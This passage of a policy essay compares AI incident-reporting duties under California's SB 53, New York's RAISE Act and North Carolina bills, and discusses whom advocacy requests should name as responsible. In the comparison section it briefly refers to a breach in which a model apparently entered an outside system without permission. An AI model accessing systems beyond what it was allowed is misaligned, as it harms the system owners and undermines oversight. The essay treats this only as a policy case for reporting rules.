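The emergency office can't widen the law's definition or fine anyone, so a request for either would fail. It can decide how to handle the information it receives, which is still unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, treats the sorting of incident information as one of the main choices California faces. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what will happen after the office receives a report. The office's first annual summary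 to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027. Anyone can check whether it arrived on time in the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, which has a space for the filing date.

### Comparison with duties already in law

The 72-hour deadline in these requests is not unusual. New York will soon require it, and a bill in North Carolina would too.

| Measure | Status | Who reports to whom | Usual deadline | Enforcement |
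|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
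| North Carolina's Senate Bill 735 | In committee since March 2025 | Developers to the attorney general | 72 hours | By the attorney general |

California and New York both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In those cases the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also varies the deadline with severity. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting.

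The requests differ from the two state laws mainly in what they cover. New York has a shorter deadline than California but defines a critical safety incident in nearly the same terms, so its law might not have produced a report on the Hugging Face breach either. Dropping the requirement that someone be hurt would fix this, but a very broad definition could flood the office with trivial reports, so the example covers only cases where a model enters an outside system without permission. Companies may object that they know little after 72 hours, but both states let them file an amended report later.

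SB 53 has a smaller gap that a careful request could close. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the law penalizes only large developers that don't. Crawford and Ostrom call a requirement a rule only if it comes with a penalty, so for smaller developers this one is a norm.

### How naming can go wrong

An author can easily pick the most visible actor instead of one with the power to act. After the Hugging Face breach, the emergency office was an obvious target for complaints because it runs the reporting system, but it could not demand a report that the law didn't require. An author can avoid this mistake by first finding the clause that gives the addressee the necessary power.

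Naming one party can also relieve others of responsibility. North Carolina's House Bill 934, which is still in committee, would make a professional, such as a lawyer, solely responsible to the client for errors made while using AI, and would shield the developer. The bill is clear about who is responsible, but it would leave the developer with less reason to fix a fault that affects thousands of professionals. Saeri and colleagues also warn of the opposite danger, an "accountability sink" in which so many actors share responsibility that none of them takes it. They suggest leaving primary responsibility with developers and governance actors and treating everyone else's efforts as extra protection. A request can do this by giving each party its own task, so that one party finishing its task doesn't excuse the others from theirs.

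A precise request also lets opponents see what they could lose, which is one reason some coalitions begin with a vague statement. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made some incidents reportable only if they had caused actual harm. Scott Wiener, the law's author, now calls the narrower version a mistake, according to Pho.

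Wiener may have had little choice about making the two concessions, since the governor had already vetoed a tougher bill. The state would still learn about most incidents with a lower penalty, provided companies generally obey the law, but a narrower definition lets even a company that obeys perfectly leave some incidents unreported. If supporters of a reporting law have to compromise, they should probably accept a lower penalty first.

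Finally, an author can name an actor to pass on responsibility. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a national policy framework for AI. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), Tom Wheeler and Bill Baer accuse the administration of handing AI policy to lawmakers in a series of "Congress should" platitudes. They complain that the framework lists AI's harms but doesn't hold accountable the companies whose decisions caused them. They want an expert federal agency that can set enforceable rules.

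There is a good case for leaving much of this to Congress. Only Congress can pass a law that binds companies nationwide, and it would have to create and fund the agency that Wheeler and Baer want. A statute is also harder for the next president to undo than an executive order. The administration argues that one national law would be better than a patchwork of state laws. A developer may well agree if it has 15 days to report an incident in California but 72 hours in New York.

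The criticism is more convincing about what the White House could do itself. It could send Congress a draft bill, ask a specific committee to vote by a set date, and use the powers its agencies already have. These steps matter because Congress acts on clear requests less often than agencies do, according to GAO's records. For example, the president could ask Congress for a national 72-hour rule for reporting incidents and, while Congress debates it, tell the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to start accepting voluntary reports.
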